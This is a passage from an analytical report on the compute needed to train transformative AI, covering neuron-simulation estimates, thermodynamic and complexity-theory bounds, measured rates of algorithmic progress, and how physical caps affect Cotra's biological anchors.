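Nobody knows which details of the brain a program could leave out, so estimates of the computation needed to simulate it vary enormously. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that it takes 1e15 FLOP/s to model the average activity of groups of neurons and 1e43 FLOP/s to model the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants in a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the necessary level of detail to require between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s.

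Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure the complexity of a single neuron by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. They started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of large neuron, from a rat's cortex. They sent random signals to its synapses and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. One artificial unit was enough to imitate a textbook neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Fully connected networks failed to imitate the detailed cell, and the smallest network that fitted it well had seven layers of 128 channels each.

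Carlsmith calculates that this network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond of neuron activity, or 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 neurons, that is 2e21 FLOP/s, listed as about 1e21 in the earlier comparison of his methods.

The figure probably overstates what a neuron does. More than half of the steps are in the first layer, which multiplies 35 milliseconds of recent history at 1,278 synapses by 128 sets of weights. If each synapse receives one spike per second, 99.9% of those multiplications are by zero (own arithmetic). Carlsmith also notes that a network with a single hidden layer was enough without NMDA receptors. Most of the computation therefore comes from modeling those receptors.

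*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduces an artificial neuron with a slowly fading memory that matches the same kind of detailed cell with a few thousand parameters instead of millions. The table compares it with the simpler models that Carlsmith lists. The row for this neuron assumes 5,000 parameters, each used once per millisecond (own estimate).

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | For 1e11 neurons |
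|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire (adds inputs, fires at a threshold) | 5e3 to 1.3e4 | 5e14 to 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley (equations for each membrane current) | 1.2e6 | 1.2e17 |
| Expressive leaky memory neuron | 1e7 | 1e18 |
| Seven-layer network | 2e10 | 2e21 |

The programs in the last two rows imitate the same kind of cell with similar accuracy, but their estimates differ by a factor of 2,000. Three years of work on better programs reduced by that factor the largest estimate that came anywhere near the Landauer cap.

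Some evidence points the other way. Carlsmith's caution about the work by Beniaguev and colleagues being unpublished no longer applies, because *Neuron* published it in 2021. The source for this is *Paper of the month* (2021) from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where they work. Human neurons also seem harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tested fitted a human cell less well than the corresponding rat cell.

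But a neuron that is hard to predict may do little useful computation. Carlsmith points out that a supercomputer can predict a hurricane, but this doesn't mean the hurricane could do the supercomputer's other tasks. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that takes a seven-layer network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Open Philanthropy he was very sceptical that one neuron could learn such a task.

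Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's study, gave a structural reason to expect that modeling a neuron's branches adds only a modest amount of computation. The branches that collect a neuron's inputs merge like those of a tree, so signals can't combine in more places than there are inputs. If each addition takes one FLOP and each transformation of a branch's total takes ten, a model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP if it ignores the branches and 1,120 if it includes ten branches that each transform 100 inputs. The worst possible tree takes about 11 times as many FLOP as the model without branches. Carlsmith notes that this argument assumes the program updates every input at every time step. If the program does arithmetic only when a spike arrives, the branches could account for most of the computation and raise the total 100-fold or more.

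The overhead of simulating a brain depends partly on when the program updates synapses. For the same model of the brain, updating all 1e14 to 1e15 synapses every millisecond takes 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, while updating a synapse only when it receives a spike takes 1e13 to 1e15.

### Training, and arithmetic that goes to waste

Training a model means running it repeatedly and adjusting it after each batch of attempts. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in one training run, and a larger version played 29 million. Carlsmith treats training as a way to turn computation into software that nobody knows how to write. If someone handed over the finished program, no training would be needed, so no physical law determines how much computation training takes. But a very efficient program may exist that no practical training process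 would find. Forecasters need to know how much computation the best program that people can find would use, which may be far more than the true minimum.

The ratio of peak to delivered operations is the smallest of the four and the easiest to measure. Google reported in 2022 that the chips training PaLM ran at 57.8% of their peak rate. Only 46.2% of the peak went to arithmetic the model required, because the chips recalculated some intermediate results they had no room to store. Eugene Izhikevich had a more extreme version of this problem when he simulated a brain-sized network. Storing the strengths of its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program recalculated the wiring at every time step.

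### The least energy a whole task can use

Physics might still help if it set a minimum on the operations a task needs. The closest it comes is the generalised Landauer bound applied to the whole task, which gives a minimum heat of kT ln 2 for each bit by which the input's entropy exceeds the output's. A machine would reach this minimum if it erased everything except the answer and wasted no energy along the way. Carlsmith gives reviewing a scientific paper as one example of a task. A paper of 60,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, holds at most 480,000 bits, and a verdict of accept or reject is one bit, so the minimum heat is at most 1.4e-15 joules. A human reviewer's brain, at 20 watts, uses that much energy in less than a tenth of a femtosecond (own arithmetic).

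Converting this into a number of operations gives a very weak lower bound. If each 8-bit FLOP can erase up to 8 bits, erasing 480,000 bits takes at least 60,000 FLOP, or one for each character. A brain working at 1e15 FLOP/s for eight hours would perform 2.9e19 FLOP, about 500 trillion times as many (own arithmetic). The bound shows at most that the reviewer must read the paper. Even that overstates the result, since a machine can clear memory without doing any arithmetic, and one that keeps the paper has nothing to erase.

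Training gives a similar result. A training set of 15 trillion tokens holds at most 2.4e14 bits at 16 bits per token, and erasing it takes at least 0.7 microjoules. Doing 1e25 FLOP on H100s takes about 7e12 joules, roughly 19 orders of magnitude more (own arithmetic).

Better physics won't close this gap, because neither Landauer's bound nor the Margolus–Levitin theorem sets a minimum number of steps for a computation. Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and a computation can take any number of steps without erasing any. Bennett's reversible machine could run for 1e30 steps and still have only its input to erase. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits only how many steps a machine can take per second.

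### What mathematicians can prove

Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many steps problems require, has satisfying answers for only a few practical problems.

A program that sorts five items by comparing two at a time needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. The items can arrive in 120 different orders, and the program has to tell all of them apart. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can separate at most 64 orders, while seven can separate up to 128. A known method sorts five items in at most seven comparisons.

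Sorting n items by comparing pairs takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, a standard method that repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 18.95 million. That is at most 2.5% above the minimum (own arithmetic), so no future comparison-based method can reduce the worst-case count by more than that.

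Even this minimum applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A program can instead sort 32-bit numbers into 256 piles by their last eight bits, then by the next eight, and so on. This puts a million numbers in order in four passes without comparing any of them.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in running neural networks, has no such settled answer. The school method multiplies two n-by-n grids of numbers using n³ multiplications. Most people assumed this was the best possible until 1969, when Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large grid is a 2-by-2 grid of smaller grids, so his method can be applied again at every level. For two 1,024-by-1,024 grids, it reduces 1.07 billion multiplications to 282 million but requires extra additions (own arithmetic).

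Mathematicians describe such methods by the exponent of n. Strassen's is about 2.81, and the record fell to 2.376 by 1990 and about 2.3713 by 2024. The only proven lower limit on the exponent is 2, because any method has to read all the numbers. For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, the school method takes 1e12 multiplications, while a method at the limit would take on the order of 1e8. The most common calculation in AI could therefore have an overhead of anything up to a factor of several thousand (own arithmetic).

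The record methods for multiplying matrices are useless in practice because they save work only on matrices too large for any computer. Small improvements still turn up after decades of research. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for algorithms, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs.

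Less is known about the minimum computation that harder tasks need. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every possible function of n input bits needs a circuit of roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, so tasks that need enormous circuits certainly exist. His proof works by counting and doesn't identify any of them. For a specific problem whose answers are easy to check, the best proven lower bound on general circuits is only slightly more than three gates per input bit. A task like reviewing a paper isn't defined precisely enough for a theorem to apply to it.

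The minimum also depends on memory. A machine that had stored the answer to every question it would be asked could look up each answer with no arithmetic. Carlsmith excludes this case by assuming that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant. This assumption is sensible, but it means that the number of FLOP a task needs has no exact value.

### Measuring how fast overhead shrinks

Since nobody knows the minimum, researchers measure how quickly programs improve, usually by the fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In an early example, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the training computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year (own arithmetic).

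Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and about 1,000 in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study and puts the yearly factor between 2 and 6.

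The most thorough attempt to update the figure came in December 2025 from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to solve a practical problem first. Tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a decade of models. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests, and fitted a capability C to each model and a difficulty to each test, so that a model scores about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Then they related capability to training computation F:

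C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Separating the two requires models that differ only in computation. The estimate uses three families of such models, all made by Meta, whose average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

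A rough check supports the central estimate. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 to be explained by extra computation. With the same k, computation would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year (own arithmetic), close to the fivefold growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest models.

The uncertainty is nonetheless huge, from 1 to 50 times a year. It comes mostly from k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Two of the families, Llama and Llama 2, give rates of 5 and 4. Llama 3.1 gives 20, because its capability rises less with computation and the formula attributes the rest to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of that result but found no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the central rate would be between 4 and 5 (own arithmetic). When they tracked the models with the best algorithms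 instead of the most capable ones, the rate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

Any estimate of b includes more than better algorithms. The families hold data as well as algorithms constant, so b also rises when developers choose better training text. Some of that text comes from other models, whose computation the formula leaves out. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore excluded models trained directly on the outputs of larger ones, but a developer's use of synthetic data is harder to detect. Test scores also depend on how much computation a model uses while answering. Recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, reach a given score partly by using more computation when they run, which the formula counts as a reduction in training computation.

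### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold cumulative gain between 2012 and 2023, which averages a factor of 2.5 per year (own arithmetic). They then removed well-known improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed without each one.

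Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

The rest seems to depend on scale. The LSTM, an older network, reads text one token at a time, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares all the tokens in a passage with each other. At the weakest performance level tested, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, and at a better one it needed 29 times less. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A second change, in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training data, adds a factor of 3.7.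 Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360, and the two large changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

This account is extrapolated over many orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of more than six. It is consistent with a separate criticism by Parker Whitfill, who argued that the 2024 method doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger budgets, since the two grew together. Gundlach and colleagues report that correcting for this might reduce the total gain about tenfold, which would lower the yearly rate to a factor of about 2 (own arithmetic).

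If they are right, the rate of 3 times a year depends on the scale of training as well as on algorithms, and someone training a small model benefits much less. The rate also depends on the starting point. The gains from 2017 to 2023 come to about 3.9 times a year measured against an LSTM, but only about 1.5 times against an early Transformer at the same scale (own arithmetic).

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year and assume that it comes from experiments, which need chips. In their model, algorithmic quality grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental computation, so if that computation grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast too. They acknowledge that this assumption is disputable, and it would fail if AI systems could speed up research without more chips.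 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats that as a real possibility, because algorithmic research is intellectual work that AI may automate fairly early.

### Ten years at three times a year

Suppose that training some system would take 1e30 FLOP with the methods of 2025. Running at half their peak rate, 100,000 H100s would need 634 years to do it. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold every year for ten years, it would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the same chips could finish in about four days.

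Much of the argument about physical limits concerns smaller factors. Whether a brain erases one bit or eight for each equivalent FLOP changes Carlsmith's cap by a factor of eight, which is equivalent to less than two years of algorithmic progress at this rate. Under the Ho ceiling, chips of the current type could become about 130 times more efficient than a B200 at 16 bits, which is equivalent to about four and a half years of that progress. The table shows how the result changes with the rate (all figures in this example are this report's own calculations).

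| Yearly gain | Basis | Fall in ten years | 1e30 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, against an early Transformer | 1.8 OOM | 1.7e28 |
| 1.7 times | 3 times a year, slowed by halving the growth of computation | 2.4 OOM | 4e27 |
| 2 times | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, corrected for larger budgets | 3.0 OOM | 1e27 |
| 3 times | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 4.8 OOM | 1.7e25 |
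| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues, central estimate | 7.8 OOM | 1.7e22 |

The full range given by Ho, Denain and colleagues, a factor of 1 to 50 a year, would allow anything from no change to 17 orders of magnitude of improvement over a decade. At a factor of 6 a year, after ten years a single H100 could finish the job in about a year, which suggests that a rate this high can't last a decade.

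Any of these trends must stop when programs reach the minimum computation the task requires. At a threefold improvement each year, a program with an overhead of 1,000 would reach that minimum in a little over six years. If software could improve by another 12 orders of magnitude, as Forethought guesses, the trend could continue for 25 years. Neither thermodynamics nor complexity theory can be used to determine which figure is closer, so forecasters have to extend the trend without knowing where it ends.

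## What the caps do to the biological anchors

To get a date by extending a trend in algorithms, a forecaster also needs a starting requirement. The best-known set of starting requirements comes from Cotra's 2020 report, which gives six estimates, called biological anchors, of the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Each estimate starts from a quantity in biology. Cotra put a 90% probability on one of them being roughly right and 10% on even the largest being too small.

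### The six anchors

The *lifetime anchor* is the smallest. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years) performs 1e24 FLOP. Cotra doubted that machines would learn as efficiently as children. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of practice at the video game StarCraft II. Evolution also gave babies instincts about faces, language and physics. She therefore multiplied the anchor by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, and got 1e27 FLOP.

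For the three *neural-network anchors*, she used her formula F × H × K × P^α, with F at 1e16 FLOP/s and P at about 3e14 parameters. The three anchors differ only in H, the time the model acts before it gets feedback:

- *Short horizon:* 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- *Medium horizon:* 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about 9 hours.
- *Long horizon:* 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year.

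A model that needs one year-long attempt for each of its 3e14 parameters would take 1e16 FLOP/s × 3e7 seconds × 3e14 attempts, or about 1e38 FLOP (own arithmetic). This is her median for the long horizon.

Cotra was most uncertain about H. Answering customer calls probably has a short horizon, because a trainer can judge each reply within minutes. Learning a new profession may have a long one, because the result takes months to appear. In her simple model, developers spend a fraction q of the training data on skills that take one second, the same fraction of what is left on skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. The training requirement is proportional to H, so it is about 150,000 times larger in the second case (own arithmetic).

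The *genome anchor* keeps the brain-based F but replaces 3e14 parameters with 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The horizon is 1 to 32 years, as it was for evolution, and the median is 3e33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, and cited mice as evidence. The mouse genome is about as long as ours. If genome length determined how much computation learning to learn requires, training a mouse-sized network to pick up new video games would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020, and nobody had done it.

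The *evolution anchor* is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10,000 FLOP/s. With 1e21 of them alive at any time for 1e16 seconds, the total is 1e41 FLOP. Later accounts quote higher figures, such as 1e45 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but her report uses 1e41. She thought people could improve on natural selection by using smaller populations and less noisy tests of ability, but kept the median at 1e41, partly to offset things she might have left out.

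Some of these distributions put substantial probability on amounts of computation that companies could already buy. Cotra thought that if that much were enough for transformative AI, someone would already have bought it. She therefore removed all probability below 1e23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and some of the probability between 1e23 and 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 1e28. The table gives her medians and weights, along with the largest reduction in computation she allowed from better algorithms by 2100.

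| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight | Largest saving from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 2 OOM |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 3 OOM |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 5 OOM |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% | not estimated |

If each distribution extends three to five orders of magnitude on either side of its median, the median of the mixture is near 1e35 FLOP (own estimate).

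To turn a requirement into a date, she assumed algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. Chips would halve in price every two and a half years until they were a million times cheaper, and spending on one training run would grow to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. Under these assumptions and 3% economic growth, someone could buy about 3e35 FLOP for one run in 2100 (own arithmetic). She assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement was larger than the evolution anchor.

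### Why the dates moved

The report's median of 2052 was too late mainly because algorithms improved faster than Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the report's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Over five years, these rates compound to 600-fold and 140,000-fold gains (own arithmetic). Cotra's figures for spending and chip prices were fairly close, but she assumed algorithms would improve about 30% a year, and they improved about 200%.

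She had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a vague goal like transforming the economy. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the error differently, arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which people had already found most of the savings, and that progress is faster on the hardest tasks.

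Newer estimates mostly agree with the faster rate. The 2024 estimate of a threefold gain each year is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which gives a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months for the time it takes the required computation to halve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that with two other estimates and gets halving times between 6 and 8 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is the outlier. It measures how fast the least training computation used to reach each level of ability falls. Forecasters can use that rate to estimate how quickly others can copy a capability, which may be much faster than leading developers reach new ones.

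By 2022 Cotra's own median had also moved, to 2040. She had come to think that a model able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough for transformative AI, because it would speed up everything after it. Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that need had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. More recently, for a milestone much easier than transformative AI, she has given a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gave about 5% and 10% for the same years. Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up its own development, and got a median of 2043. Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

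Training runs have grown too, but they remain far below most of the anchors. The largest published estimate for a run up to 2026 is about 5e26 FLOP, 20 times less than the lifetime median and 20,000 times less than the short-horizon median. But the medians are for 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, 5e26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms (own arithmetic), which is 12 times the lifetime median and about 80 times less than the short-horizon median. No model has made the economy grow ten times faster, so roughly half of the 5% weight on the lifetime anchor should probably be removed.

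*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also says that experience has ruled out the anchor based on seconds, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured them doing tasks that take hours. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, while H is how long a model acts in training before it gets useful feedback. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now handle tasks of several hours, which suggests that quick feedback can be enough to learn long tasks. That favours the short-horizon anchor, but the evidence is mixed because developers now also train models on longer tasks.

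### The brain cap applied to each anchor

The brain runs on 20 watts, so Landauer's bound limits it to about 7e21 bit erasures per second, or 7e21 FLOP/s if one FLOP is enough to replace each erased bit. Five of the six anchors use the brain's FLOP/s, so this cap could in principle limit all five.

For the lifetime anchor, the calculation is one multiplication:

7e21 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 7e30 FLOP.

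The lifetime anchor's central estimate is 1e24 FLOP, and the cap is seven million times higher. The cap removes only the cases in which the brain does more than 7e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave about 5% to anything above 1e21 FLOP/s, for one kind of brain model. With a weight of 5% on the lifetime anchor, the cap removes at most about 0.25% of the total probability (own arithmetic).

Even that 7e30 FLOP is a limit on what a brain computes between birth and age 32. It would be enough to train a machine only if the machine started with whatever a newborn has and learned as efficiently as a child. Cotra's factor of 1,000 for less efficient learning raises the figure to 7e33 FLOP, and physical limits don't determine whether that factor should be 1,000, 10 or a million.

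The brain's speed enters the genome anchor once, through F, but it enters the neural-network anchors twice, because P also depends on F. Their requirement therefore grows as F^1.8, given her scaling exponent of about 0.8. The table shows how each median changes if the brain runs at the cap. The last column gives the brain speed above which even the 3e35 FLOP available in 2100 would not be enough, after the full saving from algorithms (own arithmetic throughout).

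| Anchor | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 7e21 FLOP/s | Out of reach in 2100 if the brain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before the adjustment for affordable runs | 1e27 | 7e33 | 3e25 FLOP/s |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 2e43 | 4e18 FLOP/s |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2e40 | 1e20 FLOP/s |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 6e46 | 2e17 FLOP/s |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2e50 | 7e15 FLOP/s |

If the brain's computation is set at the cap, all three neural-network anchors require more computation than all of evolution. A figure like 2e50 is not a useful upper limit on training for a forecaster.

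The last column shows why the cap can't shift the dates either. Under the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, the model already puts transformative AI after 2100 if the brain performs more than about 2e17 FLOP/s. The cap only excludes speeds about 40,000 times higher than that, so it removes cases already counted as "not by 2100". A cap would have to be around 1e17 FLOP/s or lower to bring the median date forward. Counting ATP molecules gives a tighter cap of 2e19 to 2e20 FLOP/s, which is still too high.

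The lifetime anchor is the exception, because its requirement would be affordable in 2100 even with the brain at the cap. For this anchor, the bound removes some cases that would have produced a date, but they make up a fraction of a percent of the forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly reports that the estimates barely change if a forecaster keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

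### The biosphere's energy

The cap on the evolution anchor has to come from the energy available to living things, because the anchor doesn't depend on the human brain. Photosynthesising organisms capture roughly 1e14 watts of sunlight. Over a billion years that is about 3e30 joules, enough to erase about 1e51 bits at room temperature (own arithmetic). Even if one FLOP took 512 erased bits, as in an efficient 8-bit multiplier, that energy would be enough for tens of millions of times the anchor's 1e41 FLOP.

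Animals get only a small part of the captured energy, and nervous systems get a small part of that. If nervous systems got one part in 100,000 of the captured energy, that would be enough for 1e46 erasures. Cotra assumes that all the ancestors alive at one moment together perform 1e25 FLOP/s. At Landauer's bound, with one erased bit per FLOP, this would take about 29 kilowatts (own arithmetic), and real nematodes must use vastly more than that.

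Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) likewise lowered the anchor using only estimates of the energy available to living things, not Landauer's bound. Evidence about how much energy cells actually use is far more useful here than the minimum they could use.

The evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP covers only the animals' nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating their bodies, food, predators and weather. Landauer's bound can't cap the FLOP for this part because, as with the folding protein discussed earlier, the number of erased bits does not show how many FLOP the simulation would take. The evolution anchor is therefore a weaker upper limit than its size suggests.

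### The energy bill for 1e30, 1e35 and 1e41 FLOP

The chip ceilings have a much larger effect. They concern what it would take to supply the FLOP, rather than how much computation a brain does. The table uses Nvidia's B200 at its rated efficiency, the ceiling that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for the current type of chip, and Forethought's Landauer cap for chips that erase about 10 bits per 8-bit operation. The first row is the largest published training run. All calculations in the table are this report's own.

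| Training FLOP | B200, 16-bit (2.3e12 FLOP/J) | Ho ceiling, 16-bit (2.9e14 FLOP/J) | Ho ceiling, 4-bit (4.7e15 FLOP/J) | Landauer cap, 8-bit (3e19 FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 | 60 GWh | 0.5 GWh | 30 MWh | 4.6 kWh |
| 1e30 | 120 TWh | 1 TWh | 60 GWh | 9 MWh |
| 1e35 | 12 million TWh | 96,000 TWh | 5,900 TWh | 0.9 TWh |
| 1e41 | 1.2e13 TWh | 9.6e10 TWh | 5.9e9 TWh | 930,000 TWh |

The world generates about 31,000 TWh of electricity a year. At the efficiency of a B200, 1e35 FLOP would take about 400 years of that output. At the 16-bit ceiling for conventional chips it would take about three years, and at the 4-bit ceiling about a fifth of a year. At the Landauer cap, a one-gigawatt power station could supply the energy in 39 days. So for the middle of Cotra's range, the energy needed depends almost entirely on which ceiling and number format a forecaster assumes.

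The evolution anchor is out of reach in every column. On B200s it would take 400 million years of the world's electricity. Perfect 4-bit chips of the present type would need as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about four years. Even at the Landauer cap, it would take 30 years of the world's electricity.

These figures cover only the GPUs. Cooling, networking and the other equipment in a data centre would make real bills at least two and a half times higher.

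The next table assumes that a project can use 1,000 TWh of electricity, which is a judgment call. That is about 3% of a year's world electricity and costs $100 billion at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The table shows how many times more efficient algorithms must be than in 2020 for each anchor's median to fit that budget (own arithmetic).

| Anchor | B200, 16-bit | Ho ceiling, 16-bit | Ho ceiling, 4-bit | Landauer cap, 8-bit |
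|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (1e28) | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Short horizon (1e31) | 1.2 | fits | fits | fits |
| Genome (3e33) | 370 | 3 | fits | fits |
| Medium horizon (3e34) | 3,700 | 30 | 2 | fits |
| Long horizon (1e38) | 12 million | 96,000 | 6,000 | fits |
| Evolution (1e41) | 12 billion | 96 million | 6 million | 930 |

Without better algorithms, the two largest anchors are unaffordable on any chip of the present type. The smaller of the two, the long-horizon anchor, would need a machine close to the Landauer cap. The genome and medium-horizon anchors are unaffordable on today's chips but would be affordable, or nearly so, on chips at the ceiling. These four anchors hold 65% of Cotra's probability, so the chip ceilings matter to her forecast in a way that the brain cap doesn't.

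Better algorithms quickly change most of the table. If the threefold yearly gain applies to these requirements, the six years since 2020 have already reduced them by a factor of about 730. The medium-horizon anchor is then about five times too expensive on B200s, and the long-horizon anchor about 17,000 times. At the same rate, algorithmic progress would close the long-horizon gap in about nine more years with no improvement in chips (own arithmetic).

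The limits on algorithms in Cotra's model would stop this much sooner. She let the long-horizon requirement fall by at most four orders of magnitude, to 1e34 FLOP, which just fits the budget at the 4-bit ceiling but is about ten times too large at the 16-bit ceiling. The evolution anchor can fall only to 1e36 FLOP, about 60 times too large even for ideal 4-bit chips. Her limits were guesses, and the caps on chips matter only if roughly similar limits hold. A forecaster who expects algorithms to keep improving threefold a year for another two decades can ignore the chip ceilings for every anchor in the table.

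### Whether the brain is a guide at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the resources one design uses are almost no guide to what a different design will need. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought predicting its arrival from the brain's operations per second was the same mistake.

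Astral Codex Ten restates the point with telescopes. A telescope forms an image in the same way as the lens of an eye, but the two differ by so many orders of magnitude in every important respect that measurements of the eye don't help anyone design a telescope. On this view, the evolution anchor is even less useful, because worms being eaten by other worms and researchers working in a laboratory are such different ways to find a design.

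He also argued that researchers would look for better methods for as long as the existing ones were too expensive. If scaling up 2020 methods would succeed only in the 2050s, somebody would probably find another route first. He therefore expected a date earlier than the report's, although he didn't give one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism was aimed at claims the report doesn't make. It doesn't say that people will build transformative AI by training one giant model with 2020 methods, and its computation estimates are only one input into a view about dates. Epoch AI's summary explains that training a single huge model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the year it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives, and any cleverer route would only bring that date forward. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky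 emphasized two conclusions that need few of the detailed assumptions. Models would probably reach roughly the size of a human brain within a decade or so, and if chips and software kept improving as the report projected, some very extreme milestones, including the long-horizon and evolution anchors, would probably become affordable this century.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds both sides partly right. By 2026, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared, and progress could still be measured in effective compute, as the report assumed. But his conclusion that the date would be earlier than 2050 was basically right, because existing methods succeeded sooner than expected. The bound also looks sound so far in the sense Karnofsky intended, since most of the discussion now puts the date between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who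 expect present methods to fail. But the bound was a poor guide to how early the date might be, and the report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

Physical caps support Yudkowsky's case less than they might seem to. The brain could do at most 7e21 FLOP/s and a new design could still need only a millionth of the brain's computation, so his objection doesn't count against the cap. His claim that the brain is half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit is about joules per operation, so it isn't a reason to think that a machine could manage with fewer operations. To support his argument about algorithms, he needs evidence about algorithms, such as the fall in training computation since 2020.

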